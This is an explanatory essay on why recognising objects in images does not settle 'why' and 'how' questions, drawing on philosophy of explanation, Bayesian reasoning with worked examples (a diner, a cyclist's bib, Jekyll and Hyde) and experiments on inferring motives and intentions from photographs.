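# Why recognising what is in an image does not answer "why" and "how" questions, and what commonsense knowledge adds

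## What image recognition delivers and what "why" and "how" questions ask

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from photographs and video. Its most familiar task is recognition, which means finding and naming the objects in an image. People who look at the same image usually learn more than the names of its objects. They can often say why someone is smiling, how a window broke or what an odd-looking tool is probably for, although the image doesn't show these things directly. Many researchers attribute this difference to general knowledge of how the world works, and they have tried several ways of giving machines that knowledge.

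*From Recognition to Cognition* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with a scene in a diner. Three people sit at a table with plates and cups, and a server stands beside them holding pancakes. One of the three points at another while looking at the server. A viewer understands at once that the three are eating together and ordered some time ago, and that the person standing works there and will not be joining the meal. The person being pointed at ordered the pancakes and bacon, not the cheesecake, and the server will presumably put the pancakes in front of that person next.

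An object detector gives a much sparser account. It gives each object it finds a class label from a fixed list, a bounding box (a rectangle around the object) and often a mask, which marks the object's exact pixels. Zellers and colleagues ran one such detector, Mask R-CNN, on their images. Its labels came from COCO, a standard collection of annotated photographs with 80 categories of everyday object. These include "person", "cup", "fork" and "dining table", but not pancakes, waiters or customers, so the detector labels the server and the three diners "person". Other programs add attributes, such as colours and materials, or estimate poses by locating shoulders, elbows and wrists. A pose can show that someone has stretched out an arm, and roughly in which direction.

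A longer list of categories would fill some of these gaps. Engineers could easily add pancakes, and a detector for aprons might pick out the server. "Ordered the pancakes" is harder to add, because the ordering ended before the photograph was taken and has no outline to draw a box around.

Recognition-level perception means detecting which objects, attributes, poses and visible actions are in an image, and where. Cognition-level inference means working out what the image does not show, such as people's intentions, the causes of events, the functions of objects, and what happened earlier or will happen later. Zellers and colleagues make much the same distinction, and 38 per cent of the questions in the test they built on it are "why" or "how" questions that call for an explanation.

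Recognition in this sense fits an old account of vision. David Marr, whose book *Vision* shaped the computational study of the subject, asked what it means to see and gave the plain man's answer as "to know what is where by looking" (quoted in Edelman). *Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2020) argues that "what" and "where" are too narrow a target for computer vision, and adds "why" and "how". The topics it lists as missing are functionality, physics, intent, causality and utility (roughly, what people prefer and how strongly). No pixel represents any of these, yet they govern where visible things stand and how they move. One of the paper's examples is a ketchup bottle standing upside down. A detector can identify the bottle, and a pose estimator can estimate its orientation. To explain why it is upside down, a viewer has to infer that someone turned it over so that gravity would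 bring the ketchup down to the opening, which is a conclusion about physics and about what that person wanted.

Relations and actions do not fit neatly into either level. Many systems convert a photograph into a scene graph, which Sarkar, Yu and Idris (2025) define in *Reasoning in Computer Vision* as a network whose nodes are objects and whose links carry labels such as "holding" or "next to". The graph for the diner would contain "person holding plate" and "person pointing at person". Sarkar and colleagues treat detection as the input to reasoning and count finding relations as part of reasoning. That seems too generous for "next to", which a program can often work out from the positions of two bounding boxes. "Riding" takes more than position, because a toddler placed on a stationary pony for a snapshot sits on its back just as a rider does.

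A rough way to separate recognition from inference is to ask whether a label would still be correct if facts not visible in the image were different. The diner is pointing whatever the motive. "Delivering food", which Zellers and colleagues give as an activity that a viewer has to understand, depends on what the server is about to do, since a waiter clearing the table also carries plates. By this test, "pointing" and "holding" are recognition, "delivering" is inference, and "riding" is somewhere in between.

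Zhu and colleagues treat the distinction as a matter of degree. They place things on a scale by how much invisible common sense a viewer needs to identify them. Human faces are near the visible end. Chairs are further along because they vary so much in shape, and the liquid inside a kettle is further still.

Knowledge can also help with recognition. Davis and Marcus (2015), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a photograph of the American cook Julia Child's kitchen. It shows metal bowls, a tap knob and side views of chairs that would be hard to identify out of context. Viewers also assume that there is a table under the tablecloth and a second tap knob behind the dish rack. Treating recognition as a step that finishes before knowledge is applied is therefore a simplification, but it is useful because mistaking what is in a picture and misjudging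 what it means are different errors with different remedies.

### What "why" and "how" can mean

Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, a book on the philosophy of science, updates an example of Aristotle's. A father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The reply is true but sounds impudent, because the father almost certainly wanted to hear something like "we are expecting company". If they were rewiring the house and the father feared he had caused a short circuit, the electrical answer would be the helpful one. Someone asking the same question may therefore want a person's reason or a physical cause, depending on the situation.

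A "why" question can also be about an object's purpose, as when a child asks why there is a hole in the lid of a saucepan. *Visual Understanding and Narration* (Lukin, Bonial and Voss, 2019) uses purposes in a proposed system for robots that describe the places they travel through. A robot that recognises a pot and some cereal needs further knowledge to infer that it may be in a kitchen. The system would look up that a pot is used for cooking and cereal for nourishment, and then where people usually do such things. Aristotle distinguished four types of explanatory factor, and van Fraassen suspects that even four are too few, but reasons, causes and purposes cover most of what people want to know about a photograph.

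"How" questions are at least as hard to interpret. In *The logic of how-questions*, Jaworski (2007) lists replies to "How do you dance a swing?" that would each make sense in some conversation. "First, get a good teacher" gives a means, something a person does to reach an end. A description of cells in the motor cortex firing and setting off their neighbours gives a mechanism, a process whose steps are mostly not actions. "Poorly these days", from someone with a bad knee, gives a manner. Jaworski also separates means from method, the steps that make up the activity itself, such as the dance steps. Both consist of actions, and for questions about images they can usually be treated as one category. In *"How" Questions and the Manner-Method Distinction*, Sæbø (2016) examines whether the word "how" is itself ambiguous or context determines its sense, which Jaworski left open. Whoever answers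 has to find the right sense in either case. In one of Jaworski's examples, the captain of a SWAT team asks headquarters how to disarm a bomb with four minutes left on the timer, and the reply, "Very carefully!", gives a manner when the captain needs to know what steps to take.

All six senses can come up over one restaurant table, if it holds a few more objects than the one in the photograph:

| Sense | Question | Suitable answer |
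|---|---|---|
| Why: reason | Why is the diner pointing? | To tell the server who ordered the pancakes |
| Why: cause | Why is the glass on its side? | Someone's elbow knocked it over |
| Why: purpose | Why does the cup have a handle? | So that people can lift it when it is hot |
| How: means | How did the diners get their food? | They ordered it from the server |
| How: mechanism | How does the syrup leave the bottle? | Squeezing the bottle forces it through the nozzle |
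| How: manner | How is the diner pointing? | With an outstretched arm |

The last row needs no inference. How someone does something is often visible, and so is the answer to "How many people are at the table?" "What is going to happen next?" begins with "what" but requires a prediction. The first word of a question is therefore only a rough guide to what answering it takes. To estimate how many of their questions called for explanations, Zellers and colleagues searched for "why", "how come" and "how does", but not other uses of "how".

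Jaworski describes another use of "how" that suits images well, in which a speaker accepts that something is so but asks how it could be. In his example, noticing a toddler in the middle of a commotion seems unlikely until one hears that the child was wearing yellow pajamas in a room full of pinstripes. Zhu and colleagues give a visual example, a picture in which a dog seems to float in mid-air until the viewer realises that it is standing on a glass table. The answer is an object in the scene that existing detection methods had trouble finding, and viewers look for it because they know that dogs do not float.

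### The contrast inside a why-question

Even when the sense of "why" is settled, a why-question can still have several meanings, depending on the alternatives the speaker has in mind. Van Fraassen's example is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" With the stress on "apple", the question is why he chose that fruit over the others. With the stress on "ate", it is perhaps why he did not hand the apple back to Eve untouched. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to the second question but not the first. Van Fraassen concludes that a why-question has the form "Why P, in contrast to the other members of X?", where P is the fact to be explained and X, the contrast class, is a set of alternatives. Speakers seldom spell out X because the context usually makes it obvious. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* calls the alternatives that did not come true "foils", and adds a version in which the foil is Satan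 eating the apple instead of Adam.

"Why is the diner pointing?" can likewise be read as several questions. The diner is pointing at that person rather than the third one at the table because that person ordered the pancakes. The diner may be pointing instead of speaking because the room is noisy or the diner's mouth is full. The diner is pointing now rather than five minutes ago because the server has only just arrived with the food. All of these answers could be true together, but a system that gave the last one in reply to the first question would not answer that question. The questions also depend on different parts of the photograph. The food and the direction of the finger are important for the choice of person, while the server's position is important for the timing.

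Two people who both want a physical cause may still contrast the event with different alternatives. Van Fraassen repeats an older example of a death on the road, which a physician attributes to a haemorrhage, a barrister to a negligent driver, a carriage-builder to the brakes, and a town planner to the tall shrubs at the turning. The planner holds the state of the brakes fixed and observes that the accident need not have happened if the driver had been able to see round the corner. The carriage-builder holds the shrubs fixed and observes that it need not have happened with better brakes. Nobody can do both at once, so a vision system has no single neutral choice of "the" cause to report.

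The philosopher Bengt Hannson proposed a probabilistic rule for when an answer favours P over its alternatives: A is a good answer if, given A, the probability of P is higher than the average probability of the members of X. Van Fraassen finds the rule too permissive. Nearly everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers, so by this rule the vitamin explains the recovery, even if it has no effect on colds. Similarly, "Because the diner's finger is aimed at that person" makes it practically certain that the diner is pointing at that person and not at someone else, but it explains nothing because it only repeats what the viewer could already see. Specifying the contrast identifies the question a system has to answer, but an answer must do more than make P highly probable to explain it.

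Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon object to van Fraassen's larger claim that context determines what counts as an explanation, because they think context alone cannot solve the traditional problems. They argue that anything can explain anything unless there are limits on what counts as relevant, and that such limits would make a good explanation partly objective, which van Fraassen would not want to accept. For questions about images, it is enough to accept his more modest claim that context selects among objectively relevant factors. The person asking about the pointing decides whether the question concerns the choice of target or the timing, but whether the person being pointed at ordered the pancakes does not depend on who asks.

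### Commonsense knowledge and vision-language models

To explain the pointing, a viewer draws on facts that the image does not show. Customers order different dishes. Servers bring the food and sometimes forget who ordered what. Someone who points at one person while looking at another is usually telling the second person something about the first. Commonsense knowledge is general knowledge about everyday objects, people and events that nearly every adult has. Davis and Marcus include time, space, physical interactions and people among its subjects. They observe that anyone who sees a six-foot person holding a two-foot person, and is told they are father and son, immediately knows which is which. People also know without being told that sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot, not in the pin.

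Encyclopaedic knowledge consists of specific facts that a person would look up. A photograph of the Chrysler Building in New York could call for both encyclopaedic knowledge, such as the fact that the building was finished in 1930, and common sense, such as the fact that the pedestrians with open umbrellas in front of it are trying to stay dry. A machine can have a lot of encyclopaedic knowledge and little common sense. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, worked largely by matching the words of a question with snippets of documents such as Wikipedia articles, and according to Davis and Marcus, commonsense reasoning contributed only a little to its success. Zellers and colleagues also distinguish the background knowledge that their questions require from the contents of a knowledge base. What counts as common sense depends on the audience, since how to order in a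 diner is common sense only to people who have eaten in similar places.

Commonsense generalisations also have exceptions. Davis and Marcus use the standard example that birds can fly. A reasoner should assume that a given bird can fly until it learns that the bird is a penguin. Similarly, viewers know that a restaurant dish normally goes to whoever ordered it, but one person may have ordered for the whole table.

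When Davis and Marcus were writing in 2015, hardly any program attempted inferences of this kind, and their account of what machines can do is now out of date. The systems that answer questions about images today are mostly vision-language models, which are neural networks that learn from images and text. In a common design, one part of the network, the image encoder, turns the picture into a series of vectors, or lists of numbers. A language model then takes in these vectors along with the words of the question and produces an answer piece by piece. The language model has already learned from an enormous quantity of text, which contains a great deal of common sense about restaurants and umbrellas, much of it mentioned only in passing.

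Such a model can name the pancakes and explain the pointing in a single sentence. It need not produce a list of boxes first, so an engineer can no longer inspect the recognition separately from the inference. Sarkar and colleagues also question whether these models understand what is in the image or mainly exploit regularities in language. Someone who had not seen the photograph, and was told only that a diner was pointing at a companion while a server stood by with pancakes, might well guess that the companion had ordered them.

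## The argument that labels alone cannot settle an explanation

Guessing who ordered the pancakes takes some knowledge of restaurants. Many researchers believe that explaining an image nearly always depends on knowledge of this kind, and that better recognition would not remove the need for it. Their argument has five steps:

1. Recognition yields labels and locations for what is visible in an image.
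2. Two scenes with the same labels and locations can have different explanations.
3. Labels and locations therefore do not fix the explanation.
4. What narrows the possible explanations is knowledge of how the world works.
5. That knowledge is not in the image.

People who accept all five steps usually conclude that a vision system must get commonsense knowledge from outside the image it is explaining. Step 3 follows from step 2, so the argument depends on the other four.

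### Testing the premises

Knowledge helps with recognition too, as the photograph of Julia Child's kitchen showed, though the first premise can suggest otherwise. *Object Perception as Bayesian Inference* (Kersten, Mamassian and Yuille, 2004) reviews evidence that people need prior knowledge even to see shapes. A sharply curved cylinder seen from a high angle and a flatter one seen from a low angle can produce exactly the same image on the retina, yet viewers see one definite shape because the visual system assumes certain regularities, such as that light usually comes from above. The argument is therefore about knowledge of people, objects and events beyond what recognition requires. The first premise also fits vision-language models poorly, because their image encoders pass on vectors that can hold much more detail than a list of labels.

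Scenes with the same labels can easily have different explanations. *Inferring the Why in Images* (Pirsiavash, Vondrick and Torralba, 2014) begins with photographs of a man and a woman, each sitting on a sofa. The man wants to watch television, and the woman wants to see a doctor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) describes someone who comes into the kitchen one morning and finds a plate, a cup, breadcrumbs, a jar of jam and an empty milk carton on the table. The obvious conclusion is that a housemate had a midnight snack and was too tired to clear up, but a burglar might have stopped for a bite, or a housemate might have arranged the table to look as if someone had eaten. The same evidence fits several incompatible explanations, which is called underdetermination. People usually deal with it by abductive inference, reasoning from clues to the explanation that best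 accounts for them.

The explanation is more uncertain in the kitchen example than in the sofa example. The label "person sitting on a sofa" leaves out most of what is in the two photographs, including the visible differences between a living room and a doctor's waiting room. Converting pixels into labels can lose information about a scene but cannot add any, so going back to the pixels may settle a question that the labels left open. The pixels would not help with the kitchen if the housemate had arranged the table carefully, because the staged scene and the real one would look the same.

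Soleimani, Chibani and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Graph Transformers for Hierarchical Intention Recognition from Multimodal Human Activity Sequences*, tested how well a program could infer people's activities and intentions from action labels alone. They labelled recordings of people at four levels: 58 basic actions, 39 activities, 28 low-level intentions and 8 high-level intentions, such as returning home. One program used a table to look up the higher levels from the actions a neural network had recognised. The network itself learned to predict every level from the recordings. Both were scored by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100, penalises both misses and false alarms, and gives every category equal weight. The table did slightly better than the network on activities (87.58 against 86.14), but much worse on low-level intentions (45.33 against 83.51) and high-level intentions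 (27.88 against 78.41).

Part of that gap comes from how Soleimani and colleagues built the test, since they wrote the hierarchy themselves and let the same actions serve several intentions. The lookup program also had no information about which intentions were common, and it broke ties by picking the category with the lowest number, so a better rule might have scored higher. The comparison shows how a program can recognise actions well and still have no good basis for choosing among intentions, but the 50-point difference does not estimate how often this happens in everyday life.

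A second photograph, the next minute of video or a conversation with the woman on the sofa would also narrow the possibilities, but only for a viewer who knows what the extra evidence is evidence of. Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*, paired 200 questions about videos with simpler ones that checked whether a model had recognised something it needed for the answer. Six of the seven models answered 70.5 to 86.0 per cent of the checks correctly, but scored 32.5 to 50.5 percentage points lower on the main questions. The experiment is good evidence that recognising one relevant thing is often not enough. It is weaker evidence that the models lacked knowledge, because each check covered only one necessary element and many of the models' errors came from losing track of where things were and when.

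The last premise, that the knowledge is not in the image, is true of a single photograph. One picture of a cyclist cannot show how often people cycle to work or what racers usually wear. But a program can learn both from a large collection of photographs with some information about each. The premise therefore doesn't rule out getting the knowledge from other images.

### Bayes' rule for explanations

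Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, makes the argument more precise. Kersten and colleagues use it for shapes and materials, and it works in the same way for explanations:

P(E | I) = P(I | E) × P(E) / P(I)

E is an explanation and I is what the image shows. The prior, P(E), is the probability of the explanation before considering the image. The likelihood, P(I | E), is how probable the visible cues, or details that favour one explanation over another, would be if the explanation were true. P(I) is the overall probability of those cues, and dividing by it makes the results for all the explanations add up to 1. The result, P(E | I), is the posterior, the probability of the explanation after considering the image.

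Suppose a photograph shows someone cycling along a city street, and the person must be either racing or commuting. Most people who cycle in cities are not racing, so let the prior probability be 0.10 for a race and 0.90 for a commute. The viewer then notices a number bib on the rider's back. Let the probability of seeing a bib be 0.8 in a race and 0.01 on a commute, since a few commuters may wear one for some other reason.

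| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of a bib | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.080 | about 0.90 |
| Commute | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | about 0.10 |

The two products add up to 0.089, so the probability of a race is 0.080 divided by 0.089, or about 0.90. The bib is 80 times as likely in a race as on a commute, which outweighs the prior odds of nine to one against a race.

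The viewer needs background knowledge to set both the prior and the likelihoods in this calculation. The prior depends on knowing how common races and commutes are. If the viewer knew that the photograph was taken during a weekday rush hour and lowered the prior for a race to 0.01, the same bib would raise the probability only to about 0.45. The likelihoods depend on knowing what races and commutes look like. Someone who had never heard of cycle races might take the bib for ordinary clothing, equally common on any rider. The two likelihoods would then be equal, and the probability of a race would stay at 0.10, even though that person could see and describe the bib.

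The calculation also depends on recognition. A detector with no category for number bibs would also leave the probability of a race at 0.10, even if its designers had taught it a lot about cycling. If a system can recognise bibs and checks for them but finds none, the probability falls to about 0.02. A system therefore has to distinguish a cue that is absent from one it never looked for.

Most images contain several cues, and multiplying their likelihoods together can overstate the evidence when the cues tend to occur together. If the bicycle also has a numbered plate, with the same likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.01, multiplying would raise the probability of a race above 0.99. But a commuter who still has a bib on from the weekend's race has probably left the plate on the bicycle as well. If bibs and plates always came together, the plate would add no information and the probability would remain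 0.90.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate the size of this effect for written reports that are each correct 65 per cent of the time. When three reports from one source agree, they count as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.70 if the correlation between the reports' correctness is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and one if the reports are copies. A viewer who treats related cues as independent will be too confident for the same reason.

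Bayes' rule also compares only the explanations someone has put into it. The rider might be an actor in an advertisement with a staged race, but a calculation that includes only "race" and "commute" would not reveal this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people who follow a rule of believing the best available explanation may end up with "the best of a bad lot", in van Fraassen's phrase. Thinking of the advertisement also takes knowledge that neither the prior nor the likelihood supplies.

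### A product formula that counts the prior twice

Mahmud, Barua and colleagues (2026), in *Commonsense Reasoning in Computer Vision*, a survey of the field, give a different formula for combining what a system sees with what it knows:

P(Y | X, K) = P(Y | X) × P(Y | K)

Here Y is the outcome to predict, X is the observed evidence and K is background knowledge. The paper describes P(Y | X) as the likelihood of the outcome given the data, and P(Y | K) as the prior. Both matter, but multiplying them isn't valid in general. Suppose the image and background knowledge, taken separately, each make a race 0.9 probable. The product is 0.81, so combining two indications of a race makes it less probable than either does alone. If the only alternative is a commute, its product is 0.01, and the two results add up to 0.82 instead of 1.

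Normalising, which means dividing each product by the sum of all the products, corrects the total but still counts the prior twice, because P(Y | X) is a posterior and already includes it. For the cyclist with the bib, the posterior probability of a race is about 0.90. Multiplying this by the prior of 0.10 and normalising lowers it to about 0.50.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling*, derive the correct version for a similar problem, which is how to combine detections from an ordinary camera and a thermal one. They assume that the two measurements are conditionally independent. This means that for someone who already knows what the object is, the thermal reading gives no further help in predicting how it looks to the ordinary camera. With the survey's symbols, their result is:

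P(Y | X, K) ∝ P(Y | X) × P(Y | K) / P(Y)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still need normalising. Dividing by P(Y) removes the extra copy of the prior, which restores the answer of 0.90 for the cyclist. Under the same assumption, the survey's product gives the right answer after normalising if all the explanations start out equally probable. Chen and colleagues report that treating the priors as equal worked surprisingly well in their experiments, even when some classes were much more common than others, so an invalid formula can still be useful in practice.

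Conditional independence is harder to defend for common sense than for two cameras. It requires that, given the explanation, background knowledge makes no difference to what one expects to see. That is reasonable if K is the fact that there is a race in town today. It fails if K is the fact that race organisers give riders number bibs, because this is knowledge about what a race looks like and so changes the likelihood of the bib. A version that needs no independence assumption is:

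P(Y | X, K) = P(X | Y, K) × P(Y | K) / P(X | K)

This is Bayes' rule for someone who already knows K. Knowledge appears in both the likelihood, P(X | Y, K), and the prior, P(Y | K), but the survey's formula doesn't include P(X | Y, K).

### An experiment on motives in photographs

One group of researchers tested whether knowledge from text helps a program work out why people do things. Pirsiavash and colleagues began in 2014 with 792 photographs. *Predicting Motivations of Actions by Leveraging Text* (Vondrick, Oktay and colleagues, 2016) extended the work to 10,191 people in photographs and 256 categories of motivation. Nobody could ask these people what they wanted, so paid annotators wrote down likely motives based on the photographs.

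The researchers first measured how much a person's action reveals about the motive, using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An entropy of 0 bits would mean that each action has only one possible motive. The maximum for 256 categories, 8 bits, would mean that every motive is equally likely whatever the action. The measured values were between these extremes, so actions reveal something about motives but don't determine them. This makes more precise the premise that the same labels can have different explanations.

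The program chose a motive together with an action and a scene, and in the 2014 version an object as well. It scored every possible combination using two kinds of term. Image terms used visual features from a neural network to measure how well each item suited the photograph. Text terms measured how well the items went together. The researchers calculated these by inserting the words into sentence templates, such as "action the object in order to motivation", and using a language model to estimate how probable each resulting sentence was. A sentence about sitting on a sofa in order to watch television should get a higher score than one about sitting on a sofa in order to catch a ball.

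This arrangement is a factor graph, a network in which each unknown is a node and each scoring term connects the nodes it involves. Some terms covered one item, some covered pairs and some covered three items. The program learned a weight for each term from the annotated photographs, then returned the combinations with the highest totals. When Pirsiavash and colleagues removed the three-item terms in 2014, the typical position of the correct motive in the program's list fell from 15th to 18th out of 79.

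For the larger dataset, Vondrick and colleagues had the program rank all 256 motives for each person and recorded the position of the motive the annotators had given. They reported the median position, where lower is better.

| What the program used | Median rank out of 256 |
|---|---|
| No image ("chance") | 62 |
| Image features | 39 |
| Image features, a crop of the person and text scores | 27 |
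| The same, with the true action and scene supplied | 25 |

Vondrick and colleagues obtained the "chance" median of 62 by listing the 256 motives from the most common to the rarest. A random order would give a median of about 128. In Bayesian terms, 62 is how well a program can do with the prior alone.

Image features improved the median by 23 places, and adding both text scores and the crop improved it by another 12. The text probably accounts for most of this second gain, because specifying the person made the image-only program slightly worse. When Vondrick and colleagues supplied the true action and scene, the median improved by only two more places, so mistakes about what people were doing and where they were explain little of the remaining error. They concluded that motives differ from actions and scenes, and suggested that recognising clothing and where people are looking would help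 more.

Labels appear more useful in the smaller experiment of 2014, where supplying the correct ones helped at least as much as adding knowledge from text. The image-only program had a median rank of 23 out of 79. Adding text improved this to 15, supplying the true action, object and scene without text improved it to 13, and doing both improved it to 10.

The language model was very weak by today's standards. It estimated the probability of a word from the four words before it (a 5-gram model), using counts from billions of web pages. Those counts could capture that "sofa" and "television" often occur close together, but the model couldn't interpret a description of an evening at home. The median rank of 25 therefore doesn't show how much a system with better knowledge could infer from correct labels, and today's vision-language models have learned far more from text. Text may also have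 helped for more than one reason. Vondrick and colleagues suggest that it kept the program from relying too heavily on peculiarities of its training photographs. With many more photographs, a program might have learned some of the same associations from images.

Disagreement among annotators also limits the conclusions. In 2014 Pirsiavash and colleagues repeated the annotation five times with different workers and kept the answers on which workers agreed. Workers agreed on many images, but not all. If one annotator thinks a man is holding a phone to check the time and another thinks he is taking a picture, a program that gives the second answer may differ from the first annotator without being wrong. Vondrick and colleagues chose the median rank partly because a person in a photograph can have several plausible motives.

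Showing people an image may not remove such disagreement. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) compares annotators who judged whether a statement followed from a written description with others who judged it from the matching photograph. The photograph reduced disagreement in some cases and increased it in others, while the annotators generally remained confident. People who disagree about an image may each be sure of their interpretation, so part of the error in the motive experiment comes from the lack of a single agreed answer.

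Text contained information about motives that the program had not learned from its training photographs. Even with perfect labels for actions and scenes, the program's answers were far from the annotators'. The experiment doesn't show that every system would fall short with such labels, or that knowledge has to come from text.

### The "dark matter" thesis

Zhu and colleagues defend a much stronger position. They argue that computer vision is missing five topics (functionality, physics, intent, causality and utility), which they call its "dark matter". Cosmologists cannot observe dark matter and dark energy directly, but they use a model to infer both from visible matter, and then use them to explain how the universe formed and how it moves. On their view, the purposes of objects, the forces on them and the wishes of people similarly explain why a chair in a photograph faces a table or why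 a cup is near the edge of a sink, so a system that models only the visible things will miss the reasons for their arrangement.

Part of the thesis is that a system must use what is visible to infer hidden facts, and use its knowledge of hidden facts to better recognise what is visible. Zhu and colleagues describe a courtyard filmed so poorly that a food truck or a vending machine is very difficult to detect from its shape. Knowledge of what people want can help to find it, because the paths of the people walking towards it can reveal where it is and what it offers.

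The comparison with cosmology exaggerates how hidden intentions and causes are. Intentions often leave cues that any adult can read. Zhu and colleagues themselves cite experiments in which people seem to perceive some causes as immediately as they perceive colour.

Zhu and colleagues also want researchers to stop training narrow classifiers on huge datasets and to develop systems with common sense that learn many tasks from little data. One can agree that vision needs knowledge of functions, forces and intentions without agreeing that small datasets are the way to provide it. Vision-language models acquired much of their general knowledge from enormous quantities of text and images, which is nearly the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues recommended.

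### Could one simply add more labels?

A sceptic might reply that the whole problem comes from a poor choice of labels. If "cycling" doesn't distinguish a commute from a race, engineers could add the labels "commuting" and "racing", collect a few thousand examples of each and train a classifier to predict these explanations as it would any other label.

Some explanations can be inferred from the objects in an image. *Intentonomy* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2020) contains 14,455 photographs annotated with 28 labels for intent, such as "in love" and "appreciate architecture". The labels describe why someone might post a photograph rather than why the person in it is acting, but, like explanations of actions, they go beyond naming objects. For "in love", a classifier that used only the detected objects did about as well as one that used the whole photograph, because a couple holding hands or making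 a heart sign strongly suggests that intent. For "appreciate architecture", the setting was more informative than the objects.

For a few other labels, the classifier's scores were close to random guessing, and Jia and colleagues suspect that images alone do not capture the variety within these categories. They had also left out motives such as "to be on time" and "to be efficient", because an annotator might need background information about the person to judge them. The same difficulty could easily arise with "commuting", because a photograph of a cyclist in office clothes does not show whether the rider is going to work or to lunch.

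*IntentVLM* (2026), a study of intention recognition for robots, criticises earlier methods for restricting people's possible intentions to a small vocabulary. A label also answers only one version of a why-question. "Commuting" may explain why the cyclist is on this road at eight in the morning, but not why she cycles instead of taking the bus. Engineers can add more labels, but they cannot anticipate everything someone might ask.

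Before a classifier can learn to output "commuting", annotators have to decide which training photographs show commuters, and they use their knowledge of working hours, clothing and bicycles to do it. The classifier then learns which visual details go with their decisions. By the test in the previous section, "commuting" is an inference, because a fact outside the image could make it wrong. It still depends on the annotators' knowledge when it is given as a label. The sceptic is right, however, that a program can learn some of this knowledge from labelled images and need not look anything up.

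The objection partly succeeds because "labels cannot settle an explanation" can mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that labels are insufficient. This is well supported for labels that name only objects, attributes, poses and visible actions, because the same labels can fit both a race and a commute. It is false for a list of labels that already includes the explanation, such as "commuting", though such a list covers only the explanations that someone thought of beforehand.

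A stronger claim is that pixels are insufficient for a system with no learned or built-in knowledge, and Bayes' rule gives good reason to accept it. Inferring a race from a bib requires assumptions about how common races are and how often racers wear bibs, and the image of the bib does not contain that information. Kersten and colleagues show that something similar is true even of inferring a cylinder's shape. This claim does not specify where the knowledge comes from, and a classifier trained on photographs of commuters has some of it.

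Neither the five-step argument nor Bayes' rule supports the strongest claim, that a vision system requires a separate store of knowledge, such as a database of facts about everyday life. The same priors and likelihoods could be written down as explicit facts or be implicit in a neural network's learned connections. The history of the field also counts against the claim. Mahmud and colleagues describe a shift from fixed knowledge bases before 2019, through systems that retrieved knowledge as needed, to models from 2022 onwards that absorb much of it during training and often retrieve nothing. They add that implicit knowledge is harder to inspect and control. That may be a good practical reason to keep a separate store, but it does not make one necessary for explaining an image.

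## Intentions: one movement, several possible aims

Many "why" questions about photographs are about what someone intends, meaning what the person is trying to bring about by acting. In her book *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe proposed that an action is intentional if a certain sense of "Why?" applies to it, namely the sense in which the answer gives the person's reason for acting. If a companion asks the diner "Why are you pointing at her?", the diner can reply "To show the server who ordered the pancakes." But a person who is asked "Why are you standing on my foot?" and replies "I didn't know I was" is rejecting the question, because they weren't standing on it intentionally.

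An action is what a person does, and a viewer can often see it. A motive is what makes an aim worth pursuing. An emotion is a state, such as fear or impatience, that may influence what someone does but isn't an aim. In the diner example, pointing is the action and informing the server is the intention. The motive might be helpfulness, and the person pointing might also look impatient. Researchers don't always distinguish these terms. Pirsiavash and colleagues used "motivations" for aims such as watching television and seeing a doctor, which this report calls intentions.

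In *What Do Mirror Neurons Contribute to Human Social Cognition?*, Jacob (2008) contrasts intentions with beliefs. A belief is true if it matches the world, whereas an intention succeeds if the person's action makes the world match it. This is one reason a camera cannot record an intention directly, since the people in the picture have usually not yet brought about what they intend.

People also tend to have several intentions at once, one inside another. Someone who wants to read may intend to turn on the light and, to do that, intend to press the switch with a finger. Jacob calls the larger aim a prior intention and the intention that guides the finger a motor intention. The same press would turn the light off if it were already on, so a viewer who sees only the finger cannot tell which prior intention it serves. Pointing can be just as ambiguous. In another of Jacob's examples, Jill points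 at her wristwatch in front of Bill at a party. She may want him to know that she would like to leave, or that her watch is wrong.

### Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde

*The motor theory of social cognition* (Jacob and Jeannerod, 2005) uses a more dramatic example to criticise a theory based on mirror neurons. These neurons, first found in monkeys, fire both when the animal grasps something and when it sees another animal do so. Some researchers suggested that people understand one another's intentions in a similar way, by replaying in their own motor systems the movements they see.

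Jacob and Jeannerod imagined a man who is both Dr Jekyll, a surgeon who removes the appendixes of anaesthetised patients, and Mr Hyde, a sadist who makes exactly the same hand movements on victims who are paralysed but not anaesthetised. An observer who replayed the movement might recover the motor intention of applying the scalpel to a particular spot, but the replay would not show whether the man was acting to heal someone or to enjoy their pain.

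Bayes' rule shows why. Let m be the movement and c the context, such as the room and the equipment in it. Dividing the rule for "heal" by the rule for "hurt" gives the odds between the two aims:

P(heal | m, c) / P(hurt | m, c) = [P(m | heal, c) / P(m | hurt, c)] × [P(heal | c) / P(hurt | c)]

The first ratio on the right compares how probable the movement is under each aim. If both aims lead to exactly the same movement, this ratio is 1, so seeing the movement does not change the odds. Measuring the hand more precisely would not help. Only the second ratio can then favour one aim, and it depends on the context and on what the viewer knows about such contexts.

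Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that someone cutting into another person with a scalpel is trying to heal. A photograph then shows the whole room, with no anaesthetic equipment in it. Suppose the probability of such a scene is 0.02 in an operation and 0.9 in an attack. The scene is then 45 times as likely in an attack, so the odds of healing fall to about 2.2 to 1, a probability of about 0.69. A viewer who did not know that surgeons anaesthetise their patients would have no reason to treat the missing equipment as evidence either way, and would keep the probability at 0.99.

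Context can mislead too. If Hyde worked in a real, fully equipped operating theatre, a photograph might show no sign of his aim, and a viewer would reasonably but wrongly conclude that he was a surgeon at work.

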